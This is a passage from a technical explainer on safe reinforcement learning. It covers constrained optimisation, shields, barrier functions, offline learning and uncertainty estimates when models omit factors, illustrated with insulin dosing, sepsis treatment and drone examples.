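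Training can therefore swing back and forth across the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) analyses these oscillations and changes how the multiplier updates to damp them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods do not guarantee zero violations during learning, so they cannot be the only protection for a policy that learns on a real machine.

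Constrained policy optimisation tries to respect the limit at every update by changing the policy a little at a time:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate each action's advantage, which is how much more reward ($A_r$) or cost ($A_c$) follows from it than from the policy's average choice in that state.
3. Use these estimates to find a nearby policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit.
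4. Replace $\pi_k$ with the new policy and repeat.

The third step solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi_k} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)} A_c(s,a)\right] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL} \le \delta.$$

The ratio gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than $\pi_k$. These predictions are accurate only close to $\pi_k$, so the last condition limits the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the method, proves a bound on how far one update can exceed the cost limit. In practice the algorithm solves a simplified problem, which *TRC* (2023) describes as linear in the reward and cost and quadratic in the divergence, so an update can still overshoot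 the cost limit.

### What an average limit permits

The best policy under the 1% limit gives the high dose on a randomly chosen third of evenings and the low dose on the rest. Its average risk is 1%, but on high-dose evenings the wearer faces a risk of 2%. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same weakness in driving, where a policy can stay within its limit on average and still produce short bursts of unsafe actions.

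Designers can instead limit the probability of a violation or the average of the worst outcomes. The earlier limit of 15 minutes, if applied to the average over the worst twentieth of days, would rule out the day with five hours of hypoglycaemia that the overall average allowed. However, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that all these approaches assume the constraints remain valid after deployment.

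Cost limits met in training may not hold in deployment, because training measures cost only under the training dynamics. Suppose a policy has a risk of 1%, exactly the limit, in a simulator that omits the ride that multiplies both risks by sixteen. Its risk after a ride is then 16%. With a ride on one evening in ten, its overall risk is 2.5%, two and a half times the limit.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds this kind of loss. If the transitions and costs change smoothly with operating conditions, the probability of a violation is at most $\alpha + L\Delta$, where $\alpha$ is the probability under the training conditions, $\Delta$ is the distance between training and deployment conditions, and $L$ is the sensitivity to that distance. A team can calculate $\Delta$ only from conditions it measures. If it doesn't record exercise,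 the calculated distance between an evening after a ride and an evening after reading is zero.

### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues shows how much performance a policy can lose even when the simulator omits nothing. Its policies recommend meals and insulin doses, while background insulin stays fixed. For each combination of three diabetes types and three age groups, the researchers trained a policy on one virtual patient and tested it on nine others for seven simulated days. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

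Time in range is the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The last two columns give it as a percentage.

| Algorithm | How it handles the limit | Training patient | Unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| TRPO-Lag | Lagrangian, with small policy steps | 82.8 | 74.4 |
| RCPO | Subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward | 83.0 | 74.1 |
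| CPO | Constrained policy optimisation | 87.3 | 76.7 |
| FOCOPS | A cheaper relative of CPO | 88.1 | 75.4 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 84.9 | 74.5 |
| CUP | Improves reward, then projects back towards the limit | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| PCPO | Improves reward, then projects back towards the limit | 36.7 | 38.8 |

PCPO failed even on its training patient, so we can learn little about generalisation from its result. The other seven lost between 8.4 and 12.7 points. All seven had more than 80% of time in range and a score below 5 on a clinical risk index in training, but missed both targets on the unseen patients.

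These failures happened even though the simulator blocked any insulin dose when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, kept doses at least an hour apart and allowed no more than eight a day. However, training on a single patient widens the gap, because a policy trained on only one insulin sensitivity gets no practice with others. Kwon and colleagues used one patient to represent scarce patient data, but a developer with a simulator would normally train on many virtual patients. The study did not test how much of the gap would then remain.

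### Checking each action before it takes effect

Because training limits can fail on new patients, engineers add checks that run while the policy is in use. The simplest checks are fixed rules. Kwon and colleagues' rule-based shield blocks insulin and forces a 15 g carbohydrate snack when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. It forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 mg/dL, unless at least two units of insulin are still active.

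Such rules need no forecasting model, but they assume that current glucose, its trend and the active insulin are enough to judge a dose, so they can't account for an unrecorded ride. In the earlier example, the cyclist's glucose is steady at 120, so no rule applies, but it falls to 60 within an hour.

A predictive shield looks further ahead. At each step, Kwon and colleagues' version takes the insulin doses that the policy considers most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size and forecasts the resulting glucose. If the forecast goes below 80 mg/dL, or above a similar upper threshold, the shield reduces the action's probability:

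$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{M(s,a)}.$$

Here $M$ is −5, −10 or −15 for a penalised action. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and the shield penalises only that dose, a penalty of −5 reduces the probability only to 5.7%. If the shield penalises every action it has checked, the policy becomes more likely to choose a dose that the shield never checked.

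The forecast check also pauses when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small amounts of noise in that range made the shield intervene repeatedly. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule takes over that favours carbohydrate and discourages insulin.

Tomashevskiy's shield for simulated driving limits how much of the journey's harm budget each action may use. If $R$ is the remaining budget and $n$ the number of steps left, the limit is $R/n$, or lower in dense or changing traffic. If the proposed action exceeds the limit, the shield replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle. Across four driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%.

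The budget part of the formula's limit never tightens while the shield is working, a weakness that the collision figures do not show. If every action costs no more than $R/n$, the next value of $R/n$ is at least as large. Tomashevskiy nevertheless describes the shield as growing stricter as the budget runs down. With a budget of 10 units over 100 steps, a car that incurs no cost for 99 steps may incur all 10 units on the last one. The guarantee also assumes an accurate estimate of each action's cost and an acceptable substitute in every situation, and an icy road could break both assumptions.

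### What shielding gained in the diabetes study

Kwon and colleagues added the predictive shield to all eight algorithms without retraining them. The table gives changes in percentage points. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose as a percentage of its mean.

| Diabetes type | Average gain in time in range | Smallest and largest change | Algorithms with worse variability |
|---|---|---|---|
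| Type 1 | 4.5 | −0.2 (CUP), +8.1 (PPO-Lag) | None |
| Type 2 with a pump | 7.8 | +2.0 (PCPO), +14.2 (PPO-Lag) | CUP and CRPO, by about half a point or less |
| Type 2 without a pump | 4.4 | +0.7 (TRPO-Lag), +11.8 (CRPO) | PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, by 4.4 to 5.5 |

The study reports a type 1 average of 6.08, which is close to the average without CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that did not improve. Some of the larger gains are also uncertain. RCPO gained 12.7 points in type 2 diabetes with a pump, but its results under the shield had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across the three seeds.

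Kwon and colleagues attribute the increased variability to rescue carbohydrate, which raises glucose abruptly. That is plausible for PPO-Lag without a pump, whose rate of hypoglycaemic events fell from 17.4% to 9.4%. But its variability rose from 28.9% to 33.3%, more than the marginal rise they describe as harmless.

Simple rules were better at preventing low glucose. In 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, the rule-based shield led to fewer hypoglycaemic events than the predictive one. The price was high glucose, as the results for PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes show:

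| | Hypoglycaemic events | High-glucose events | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 13.3% | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Rules | 3.5% | 14.2% | 73.2% |
| Predictive shield | 4.0% | 2.4% | 85.8% |

Forced corrections could overshoot and cause low glucose, which triggered a rescue snack and another rise. The predictive shield is clearly the better choice for PPO-Lag, but less clearly so for CRPO, where hypoglycaemic events were 2.3% with rules and 10.3% with the predictive shield. A clinic worried about lows during sleep could reasonably prefer the rules, even though they allow more high glucose.

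Rules also did better in some cases where the policy was poor. With PCPO in type 2 diabetes without a pump, time in range was 47.3% with the rules and 45.4% with the predictive shield. The predictive shield can only adjust the probabilities the policy supplies. It also ran about ten times slower than the rules for most algorithms, which matters little for a decision every five minutes but would matter for a walking robot.

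In another test, simulated patients ignored some of the recommendations. PPO-Lag's gain from shielding, averaged over all diabetes types, fell only from 5.6 points with full compliance to 5.0 with half compliance. However, Kwon and colleagues chose the best penalty separately for each level of compliance, which a developer couldn't do before deployment.

### When the forecast guarantee fails

The predictive shield comes with a theorem. Let $G_\tau(a)$ be the real glucose at time $\tau$ after action $a$, and $\hat{G}_\tau(a)$ the forecast. Suppose the forecast is rarely too high by more than a margin $\varepsilon$:

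$$P\left(\max_{\tau}\big[\hat{G}_\tau(a) - G_\tau(a)\big] \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If the shield permits only actions for which forecast glucose stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$, real glucose will stay at or above 70 mg/dL with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ over the forecast period. This follows because whenever the forecast is at most $\varepsilon$ too high, real glucose is at least $70 + \varepsilon - \varepsilon = 70$.

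Kwon and colleagues used a margin of 10 mg/dL, about twice the typical error in their main test of the forecaster. But in unseen patients grouped by age and diabetes type, the average error exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine groups and reached 30 mg/dL in children with type 1 diabetes. These averages can include errors in the harmless direction, so they do not give a value for $\alpha$, but they make a small $\alpha$ unlikely in those groups.

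Exercise violates the premise. A forecaster that omits it predicts that the cyclist's glucose will fall from 120 to 100 mg/dL. The shield permits the dose because 100 is above the threshold of 80, but her glucose falls to 60, which is 40 below the forecast. If one evening in ten follows a ride, $\alpha$ is at least 10%, and the shield fails on all of those evenings. A margin of 40 would allow for the ride, but the shield would then also block the same dose after an evening of reading, when it is safe. Setting the margin from past forecast errors, as conformal prediction does, helps only if those errors include evenings after a ride.

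An unannounced meal breaks the matching guarantee against high glucose, which holds only if real glucose rarely exceeds the forecast by more than $\varepsilon$. In the study, the forecaster received the time and size of the next scheduled meal. A real pump has that information only if the wearer enters it, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals could invalidate the forecasts.

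### Barrier functions for physical machines

Robots and aircraft often need a check many times a second, which leaves little time to simulate alternatives. A control barrier function is a function $B(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is negative wherever the machine has failed. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) gives the formal definition. The filter makes the smallest change to the policy's command $u$ that satisfies

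$$\nabla B(x)^{\top} f(x,u) \ge -\eta\, B(x),$$

where $f$ is the modelled rate of change of the state and $\eta$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $B$ changes. The condition lets the machine approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets.

Suppose a drone must stay at least two metres from a wall. If $x$ is its distance from the wall in metres and $B = x - 2$, the drone may approach at up to $\eta(x-2)$ metres per second. With $\eta = 0.5$, the limit is 4 m/s when the drone is ten metres from the wall. If a tailwind can add up to 1 m/s, a robust filter subtracts that 1 m/s and lowers the limit to 3 m/s.

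Now suppose the wind blows steadily at 2 m/s. At the two-metre boundary, the filter commands the drone to retreat at 1 m/s, but the wind pushes it toward the wall at 2 m/s. The commanded speed rises as the drone gets closer, but it matches the wind speed only when the distance to the wall is zero. The filter solves its equation correctly at every step, but the bound it uses for the wind is too low.

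*LBA-CBF* (2026) lists an unknown payload and a change in tyre friction as other causes of such failures. Its filter keeps several candidate models and compares their recent prediction errors at every step, rather than relying on one fixed worst case. The filter can adapt quickly, but at least one candidate has to resemble the real system, and the change has to affect the machine before the filter can respond. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) limits the probability of leaving the safe set and needs only the quantiles of the disturbance, but quantiles estimated in calm weather will be wrong in a storm.

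A filter can also cause harm while its safety condition holds. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives an example in which the barrier stays non-negative but another part of the system's state grows without bound. In *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), a filter keeps an aircraft's pitch rate within limits but changes the feedback loop, which then loses its guaranteed robustness margins, the amount of modelling error, such as extra lag, that it can tolerate. A filter tested on a model without fast dynamics could therefore cause the kind of instability that Rohrs and colleagues found.

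### Recovery policies

Some dangers take more than one corrected action to escape. A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when the system leaves a region the designer has chosen, and returns control once the system is back inside. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots this way. Their method reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with a standard algorithm.

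The boundary has to leave the controller enough room to recover. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the limits now from states in which the controller can keep satisfying them. A robot leaning at 20 degrees may still be upright but already unable to avoid falling. If its designer set the boundary at the largest lean from which the robot could recover on a dry floor, that boundary will allow too much lean on a wet one.

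The recovery controller can also fail. On the four-legged Ant robot, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, even though the simulation had no unmodelled factors. An unmodelled payload could make the robot leave the safe region more often and make the recovery controller less able to bring it back.

Interventions can also corrupt the data used for further training. Suppose a policy proposes 8 units of insulin, a shield reduces the dose to 2, and the patient does well. If the log stores the proposed dose, the algorithm learns that 8 units are harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends storing the action that was carried out. Daneshmand and colleagues exclude recovery actions from the calculation that updates the learned policy, but still count the rewards that follow. Their policy is trained on the assumption that the recovery controller stays active after deployment, so a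 team that removed the controller would be using the policy under conditions it was not trained for.

### Staying close to the records

A policy learned from hospital records can't practise on patients with a recovery controller, so researchers try to stop it from relying on treatments or conditions that the records barely cover. Conservative Q-learning, a common method, lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the data. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that this isn't enough, because a series of familiar actions can still lead to an unfamiliar patient state.

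Their method first learns a boundary around the recorded combinations of state and action. It then learns a transition model and uses constrained policy optimisation to find a treatment policy inside that model. Besides the medical safety limits, the policy must satisfy

$$V_{\hat{g}}^{\pi} \le \bar{c},$$

where $\hat{g}$ is 1 for a combination outside the boundary and 0 for one inside, and $\bar{c}$ limits the expected discounted number of such visits. Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under their assumptions, a policy that meets this limit is likely to stay within the recorded region for a chosen number of steps. The proof uses a polynomial boundary, while the experiments use approximations that are easier to compute.

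Restricting what the policy may do addresses the kind of model exploitation that led to the 12-unit insulin dose. Yan and colleagues estimate from the records of sepsis patients that their policy would cut mortality by 78% compared with clinicians, but they did not test it on patients. A reduction that large would be extraordinary for a new dosing rule, and errors in the estimate are a more likely explanation.

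Keeping a policy close to the data does not remove hidden confounding. In the infection example, severity affected who received the drug but was missing from the records. Half of the patients took the drug and half did not, so a policy of never treating satisfies any constraint that limits it to actions common in the records. That policy still leads to more deaths than the clinicians' decisions.

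Even a policy that copies the recorded decisions can be unsafe. Suppose a wearer normally takes 4 units of insulin with dinner but takes 2 on the one evening in ten when she plans to run afterwards. If the log omits her plans, a policy that copies her average dose gives 3.8 units every evening, nearly twice what she would take before a run. Every dose is close to the data, but the policy has no information about which evenings require the smaller dose.

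### Choosing a fallback action

Blocking an action means choosing another one. The team needs to decide in advance what the system will do when the shield rejects every proposal, and that fallback should be safe under the omissions most likely to have caused the problem. Suppose glucose stays high despite insulin. The policy can give more insulin or continue only the background rate:

| Actual cause | Give more insulin | Continue the background rate |
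|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads too high | Hypoglycaemia, possibly within an hour or two | Little immediate harm |
| An unrecorded meal | Glucose comes down | Glucose stays high for some hours |
| A leaking tube | Little benefit, because the extra dose may leak too | Ketoacidosis if nobody replaces the tube |

Neither action is safe for every cause. The background rate is the better fallback because its harm develops more slowly, which leaves time to find out what is wrong. The pump should therefore sound an alarm, prompt the wearer to do a finger-prick test and set a deadline for checking the tube. If she is asleep or alone, someone else may need to receive the alarm.

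"Do nothing" can mean either stopping treatment or leaving it unchanged. Suddenly stopping a high dose of noradrenaline is dangerous, so the fallback should usually keep the last dose that a clinician approved and call for help. But keeping that dose is also dangerous if the patient's blood pressure is already far too high. For a cyclist whose glucose is falling fast, withholding insulin is not enough, because she needs carbohydrate, which the pump can't deliver.

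Some machines have no passive safe state. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft needs control until it lands. These machines need a fallback controller that engineers have tested from the conditions in which it will take over. It should also avoid depending on the policy's sensors and model, since a fault in either could have caused the handover.

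## Estimating uncertainty when the model is wrong

A fallback controller helps only if it takes over in time. Many designs trigger it when the model's epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from limited knowledge, is high. Estimates of this uncertainty are useful when data is scarce, but if the model omits a factor, the estimates can shrink towards zero while the prediction stays wrong.

### Ensembles, posteriors and resampling

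The most common estimate comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the usual method. Each of $M$ neural networks starts from different random settings, learns from the same data and predicts a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$ for an input $x$. The total variance has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{randomness in the outcome}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \big(\mu_m(x) - \bar{\mu}(x)\big)^2}_{\text{disagreement between networks}}$$

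The disagreement among the networks' forecasts is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For a familiar insulin dose, five networks might forecast glucose of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 mg/dL, a standard deviation of 1.4. For a dose twice as large as any in the records, they might forecast 40, 65, 80, 95 and 120, a standard deviation of 27. The same review calls ensembles the de facto gold standard in deep learning because they beat approximate Bayesian methods in several independent comparisons. Their advantage shrinks once each network's own probabilities are accurate.

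A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives each possible parameter value a probability before the data arrive. It multiplies that probability by the probability of the data given that value, then rescales the products to sum to one. This gives the posterior, whose spread measures the remaining uncertainty about the parameters.

Bootstrapping refits a model to new datasets, each made by drawing records at random, with replacement, from the original. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) used it in *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* to learn doses of the blood thinners heparin and warfarin. They report 30% less variance when evaluating policies. They note that a model's structure may be wrong, but their method deals only with uncertainty about its parameters.

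All three methods usually measure how much predictions vary among models of the same form with the same inputs. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes ensemble members as models that share an architecture and training data and differ only in the random seed. If the data don't record exercise, every member leaves it out.

### Subtracting uncertainty from reward

A learner that can experiment often adds a bonus to uncertain actions so that it will try them. An offline learner can't test its guesses, so it instead subtracts a penalty that is larger where records are scarcer, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls pessimism.

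Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied the idea to a learned transition model. Their algorithm replaces the predicted reward $\hat{r}$ with

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is at least as large as the true error at every state and action, and $\lambda$ is large enough to cover the effect on later rewards, a policy's penalised value in the model can't exceed its real value. Maximising the penalised value then maximises a guaranteed minimum. For errors measured by total variation, the proof uses $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimated error of 1% cancels almost the whole of the largest possible reward for that step, so in practice the user tunes $\lambda$.

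No known estimator satisfies the condition on $u$. The algorithm uses the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which Yu and colleagues say "lacks theoretical guarantees". That number includes ordinary randomness as well as ignorance. The earlier example compared an evening spent reading with an evening after a bicycle ride. Their records were identical, so a well-fitted network would predict a standard deviation of 12 mg/dL for both. The penalty would make the policy a little more careful every night, but would not help it identify when to reduce the dose.

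In tests on simulated robots, the method had the highest average score on 6 of 12 datasets. It also learned to make a simulated cheetah jump, using only records of the cheetah running, and scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded attempt. But on a hopping robot with partly expert data, it scored 24, while a policy that copied the recorded actions scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which applies the same penalty to drug dosing, notes that the method often fails to match experts whose decisions are in the data. The robot datasets record essentially the robot's whole physical state, so they don't test what happens when a factor is missing.

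*UNIQ* (2026) describes another method, which treats states with high disagreement as forbidden. *UNIQ*'s own method first rescales the disagreement against prediction errors, because the same amount of disagreement can mean different things in different tasks. It then subtracts a multiple of the rescaled disagreement from the estimated value.

The theory behind offline learning usually assumes that the chosen class of models can represent the right answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that when it can't, the bound on performance includes an approximation error. More data reduces the sampling error in the bound but not the approximation error.

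### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Suppose that wearers of an insulin pump have hypoglycaemia on 1% of rest days and 11% of exercise days, and that they exercise on 20% of days. The overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 11\% = 3\%.$$

The records don't mention exercise, so the analyst fits a model with a single daily rate of hypoglycaemia, $q$. Hypoglycaemia occurred on 300 of 10,000 days, so the estimate of $q$ is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.3%. But the true daily rate for a patient who exercises every day is 11%.

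After these 10,000 days, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the rate would give a probability below $10^{-190}$ to a rate of 11% or more. If the records had included exercise, the 2,000 exercise days would have given an estimate of 11%, with an interval from 9.6% to 12.4%. That interval is about four times as wide as the one from the wrong model, so an analyst who compared only the widths would choose the wrong model.

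The posterior settles on 3% because that rate makes the records most probable. The average log-probability of a day's outcome is

$$0.03 \log q + 0.97 \log(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.03$. The value at $q = 0.11$ is lower by 0.0445. Each extra day therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 3% by about $e^{0.0445}$, and after 10,000 days the factor is $e^{445}$. Choosing the rate with the highest average log-probability is the same as choosing the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the process that produced the data.

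Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually puts its weight on a limited set of parameter values, even if none of them is correct. The set can contain several values, and the posterior need not settle on any one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that for smooth models with a single value that minimises the divergence, the posterior shrinks towards that value. More complicated models can behave worse. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) recounts a case in which the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad models forever, although the bad model with the most weight keeps changing.

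The interval can also be too narrow for the average it is meant to describe. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example in which the model wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is 3, a 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only about 49% of the time. The pump's interval is also too narrow if the 10,000 days come from 100 wearers, 20 of whom exercise daily while the others never do. A different sample of wearers could easily include 15 or 25 who exercise, so an interval for the average that accounts for this variation would run from about 2.2% to 3.8%.

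Ensembles fail on this example too. Five copies of the one-rate model fitted to the same records all give exactly 3%. When they are fitted to bootstrap samples instead, their estimates typically span about 0.4 percentage points from lowest to highest. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) concludes that ensemble estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out misspecification altogether. For the patient who exercises daily, the model's error is 8 points and the bootstrap standard deviation is 0.17. A pessimistic policy that used this standard deviation as its penalty would therefore subtract almost fifty times too little to guarantee anything for her.

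### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts intervals around any model's forecasts and guarantees how often those intervals contain the true value, even if the model is wrong. The analyst sets aside calibration cases, which the model didn't train on, and records the size of the error on each. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 95%, the 950th smallest error becomes the margin. If that error is 30 mg/dL, every new forecast gets an interval of 30 mg/dL either way.

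The proof requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, so the interval has a 95% chance of containing the outcome.

That probability is an average over all cases. In the exercise example, the interval could contain the outcome on every rest day and on only 75% of exercise days:

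$$0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 75\% = 95\%.$$

A patient who exercises daily would then get 75% coverage. If the share of days with exercise rose to half, average coverage would fall to 87.5%. Calibrating exercise days separately would fix this, but the analyst would have to know which days they were.

A new policy breaks exchangeability even if the patients stay the same. The calibration errors come from doses that the old policy chose. If the new policy chooses larger doses, for which the model's forecasts are worse, the old errors are little help in predicting the new ones.

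One correction reweights the old cases. In the earlier insulin example, the high dose carries a 2% risk and the low dose 0.5%. The old policy gave the high dose on 10% of evenings, and the new one would give it on half. Each high-dose evening in the records therefore counts five times and each low-dose evening 0.56 times, which raises the estimated risk from 0.65% to 1.25%.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that deploying the most ambitious policy that looks safe introduces the same selection bias as model exploitation. Using conformal intervals to choose a policy also makes the policy depend on the calibration data, which invalidates the intervals' original guarantee.

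The method limits how much more often the new policy may take any action than a trusted old policy did. It starts with a strict limit and loosens it while the estimated risk, plus a safety adjustment, stays within what the user will accept. When the new policy is in use, the method draws actions from it and rejects some to stay within the limit.

Prinster and colleagues tested this approach on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the last task, a moderate limit on risk could improve the results, because the algorithm wasted fewer tests on molecules that nobody could make. None of the tasks involves a patient who is still affected by one dose when the next is chosen. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it would not cover wearers who take up cycling after deployment. If people in the records had saved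 high doses for evenings when they planned to rest, the reweighted risk estimate would be too low.

### Shifting data and repeated decisions

Online versions of conformal prediction adjust the margin $w$ after every outcome:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,(m_t - 0.05),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With $\eta$ at 10 mg/dL, a miss widens the margin by 9.5 and a success narrows it by 0.5. The margin can stay level only if one outcome in twenty is a miss, so as long as it stays within bounds, long-run coverage approaches 95% however the data shift.

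The exercise problem remains, because if every miss falls on an exercise day, a 5% miss rate overall still means a miss on a quarter of those days. The margin widens only after a miss, so the extra width mostly goes to the rest days that follow. Outcomes must also arrive quickly. A glucose forecast can be checked within the hour, but the AI Clinician's reward depended on survival at 90 days.

A 95% guarantee for each forecast is much weaker over a series of decisions. If errors are independent, the chance that 20 forecasts in a row all fall within their intervals is only 36%. The analyst can instead use the largest error in each patient's whole course of treatment as a single calibration score. The guarantee then covers the whole course, but patients must be exchangeable and each patient counts as one case. A thousand nights of data from ten patients supply only ten cases, and a 95% interval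 needs at least 19 to have a finite width.

*PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) deals with prediction for single decisions under a new policy, and *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) deals with records collected under a policy that keeps changing.

### What can reveal an omission

A missing factor sometimes leaves a pattern in the residuals, the differences between outcomes and forecasts. On the two evenings with identical records, the model forecast 96 mg/dL, but glucose was 100 after reading and 60 after the ride. The residuals are +4 on nine evenings in ten and −36 on the tenth. They average zero, so the model looks unbiased, but a histogram would show a separate group of large errors. Plotting residuals by hour, weekday, hospital, device and person can show where such errors are concentrated.

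Unmodelled factors are harder to detect when outcomes are yes-or-no. If the same 20 of 100 wearers exercise every day, hypoglycaemia will tend to recur in those people. Over 100 days each, the data will contain about 25 pairs of consecutive days with hypoglycaemia, compared with the 9 expected if everyone had the same 3% daily risk. But if all 100 wearers exercise on random days, the expected number is 9 again, so the pairs no longer show that a factor is missing. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) finds common uncertainty estimates unreliable for misspecified models. It also uses pairs, training a model to predict two outcomes together.

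Another approach compares models that make different assumptions about what is hidden. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) trains several models that each include an invented hidden factor and reproduce the recorded decisions and outcomes. It then measures how much the models disagree about the value of a new policy. This disagreement, called delphic uncertainty, can remain even with infinite data.

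The two worlds in the earlier infection example illustrate this. The drug helps in one, where clinicians gave it mostly to severe cases, and is toxic in the other, where they gave it at random.

| Policy | Deaths if the drug helps | Deaths if it is toxic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Treat no one | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| Leave it to the clinicians | 27.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

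The models in an ordinary ensemble would all be built on the assumption that nothing is hidden, and treating no one would score best in every one of them. The value of that policy differs by 12 points between the two worlds, while the value of the clinicians' decisions is the same in both. If the penalty for this difference is more than 3.5 points, the best choice is to leave treatment to the clinicians. Pace and colleagues add such a penalty to conservative Q-learning and report that it helped on a simulated sepsis task and on real health records.

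The method can only explore hidden factors that its models include. It assumes that the factor stays fixed throughout an episode, which suits the unrecorded severity of a patient's illness better than a change during the episode, such as a bicycle ride halfway through the evening. Disagreement between the models also doesn't prove that a hidden factor exists, because a world with one and a world without one can produce identical records, and any test would flag both equally often.

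Novelty detectors measure how much an input differs from the training data, often by measuring how much the models in an ensemble disagree. They can catch a sensor fault or a dose far outside the records, but their performance varies. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on engineering simulations, explains that models which converge to similar solutions can agree closely on a wrong answer, so engineers must test whether they diverge on unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found surprisingly little diversity among networks that process data such as molecules and road maps.

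Even a perfect novelty detector can't distinguish two evenings with identical inputs. If the evenings differ only in a factor the inputs omit, the first sign of it is the outcome. The next table gives alarm rates calculated for the exercise example, but a real team would have to measure its own.

| Alarm | False alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16 pairs of consecutive days with hypoglycaemia in 10,000 days of records | About 2% of datasets | Over 90% if the same people exercise daily; about 2% if exercise falls on random days |
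| An input more unusual than 95% of familiar ones | 5% of decisions | 5% if exercise leaves no trace in the inputs |
| At least 4 days with hypoglycaemia in 30 | 1.2% of patients whose rate is 3% | 42% of patients who exercise daily |
| At least 7 days with hypoglycaemia in 90 | 1.9% of patients whose rate is 3% | 88% of patients who exercise daily |

Waiting 90 days doubles the chance of finding a patient who exercises daily, but by then she will have had hypoglycaemia on about ten days. Most alarms can still be false when the problem is rare. If 20 of 1,000 wearers exercise daily and the rest have hypoglycaemia on 3% of days, the 30-day rule will flag about 8 of the 20 and 12 of the others.

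### Handing decisions to a person

An abstention rule tells the policy when to stop and ask someone. In principle, it should do so when the harm avoided is worth more than the interruption. If $p$ is the risk when the policy acts alone, $p'$ the risk after a person's review, $L$ the cost of the harm and $c$ the cost of the interruption, the policy should hand over when

$$(p - p')\,L > c.$$

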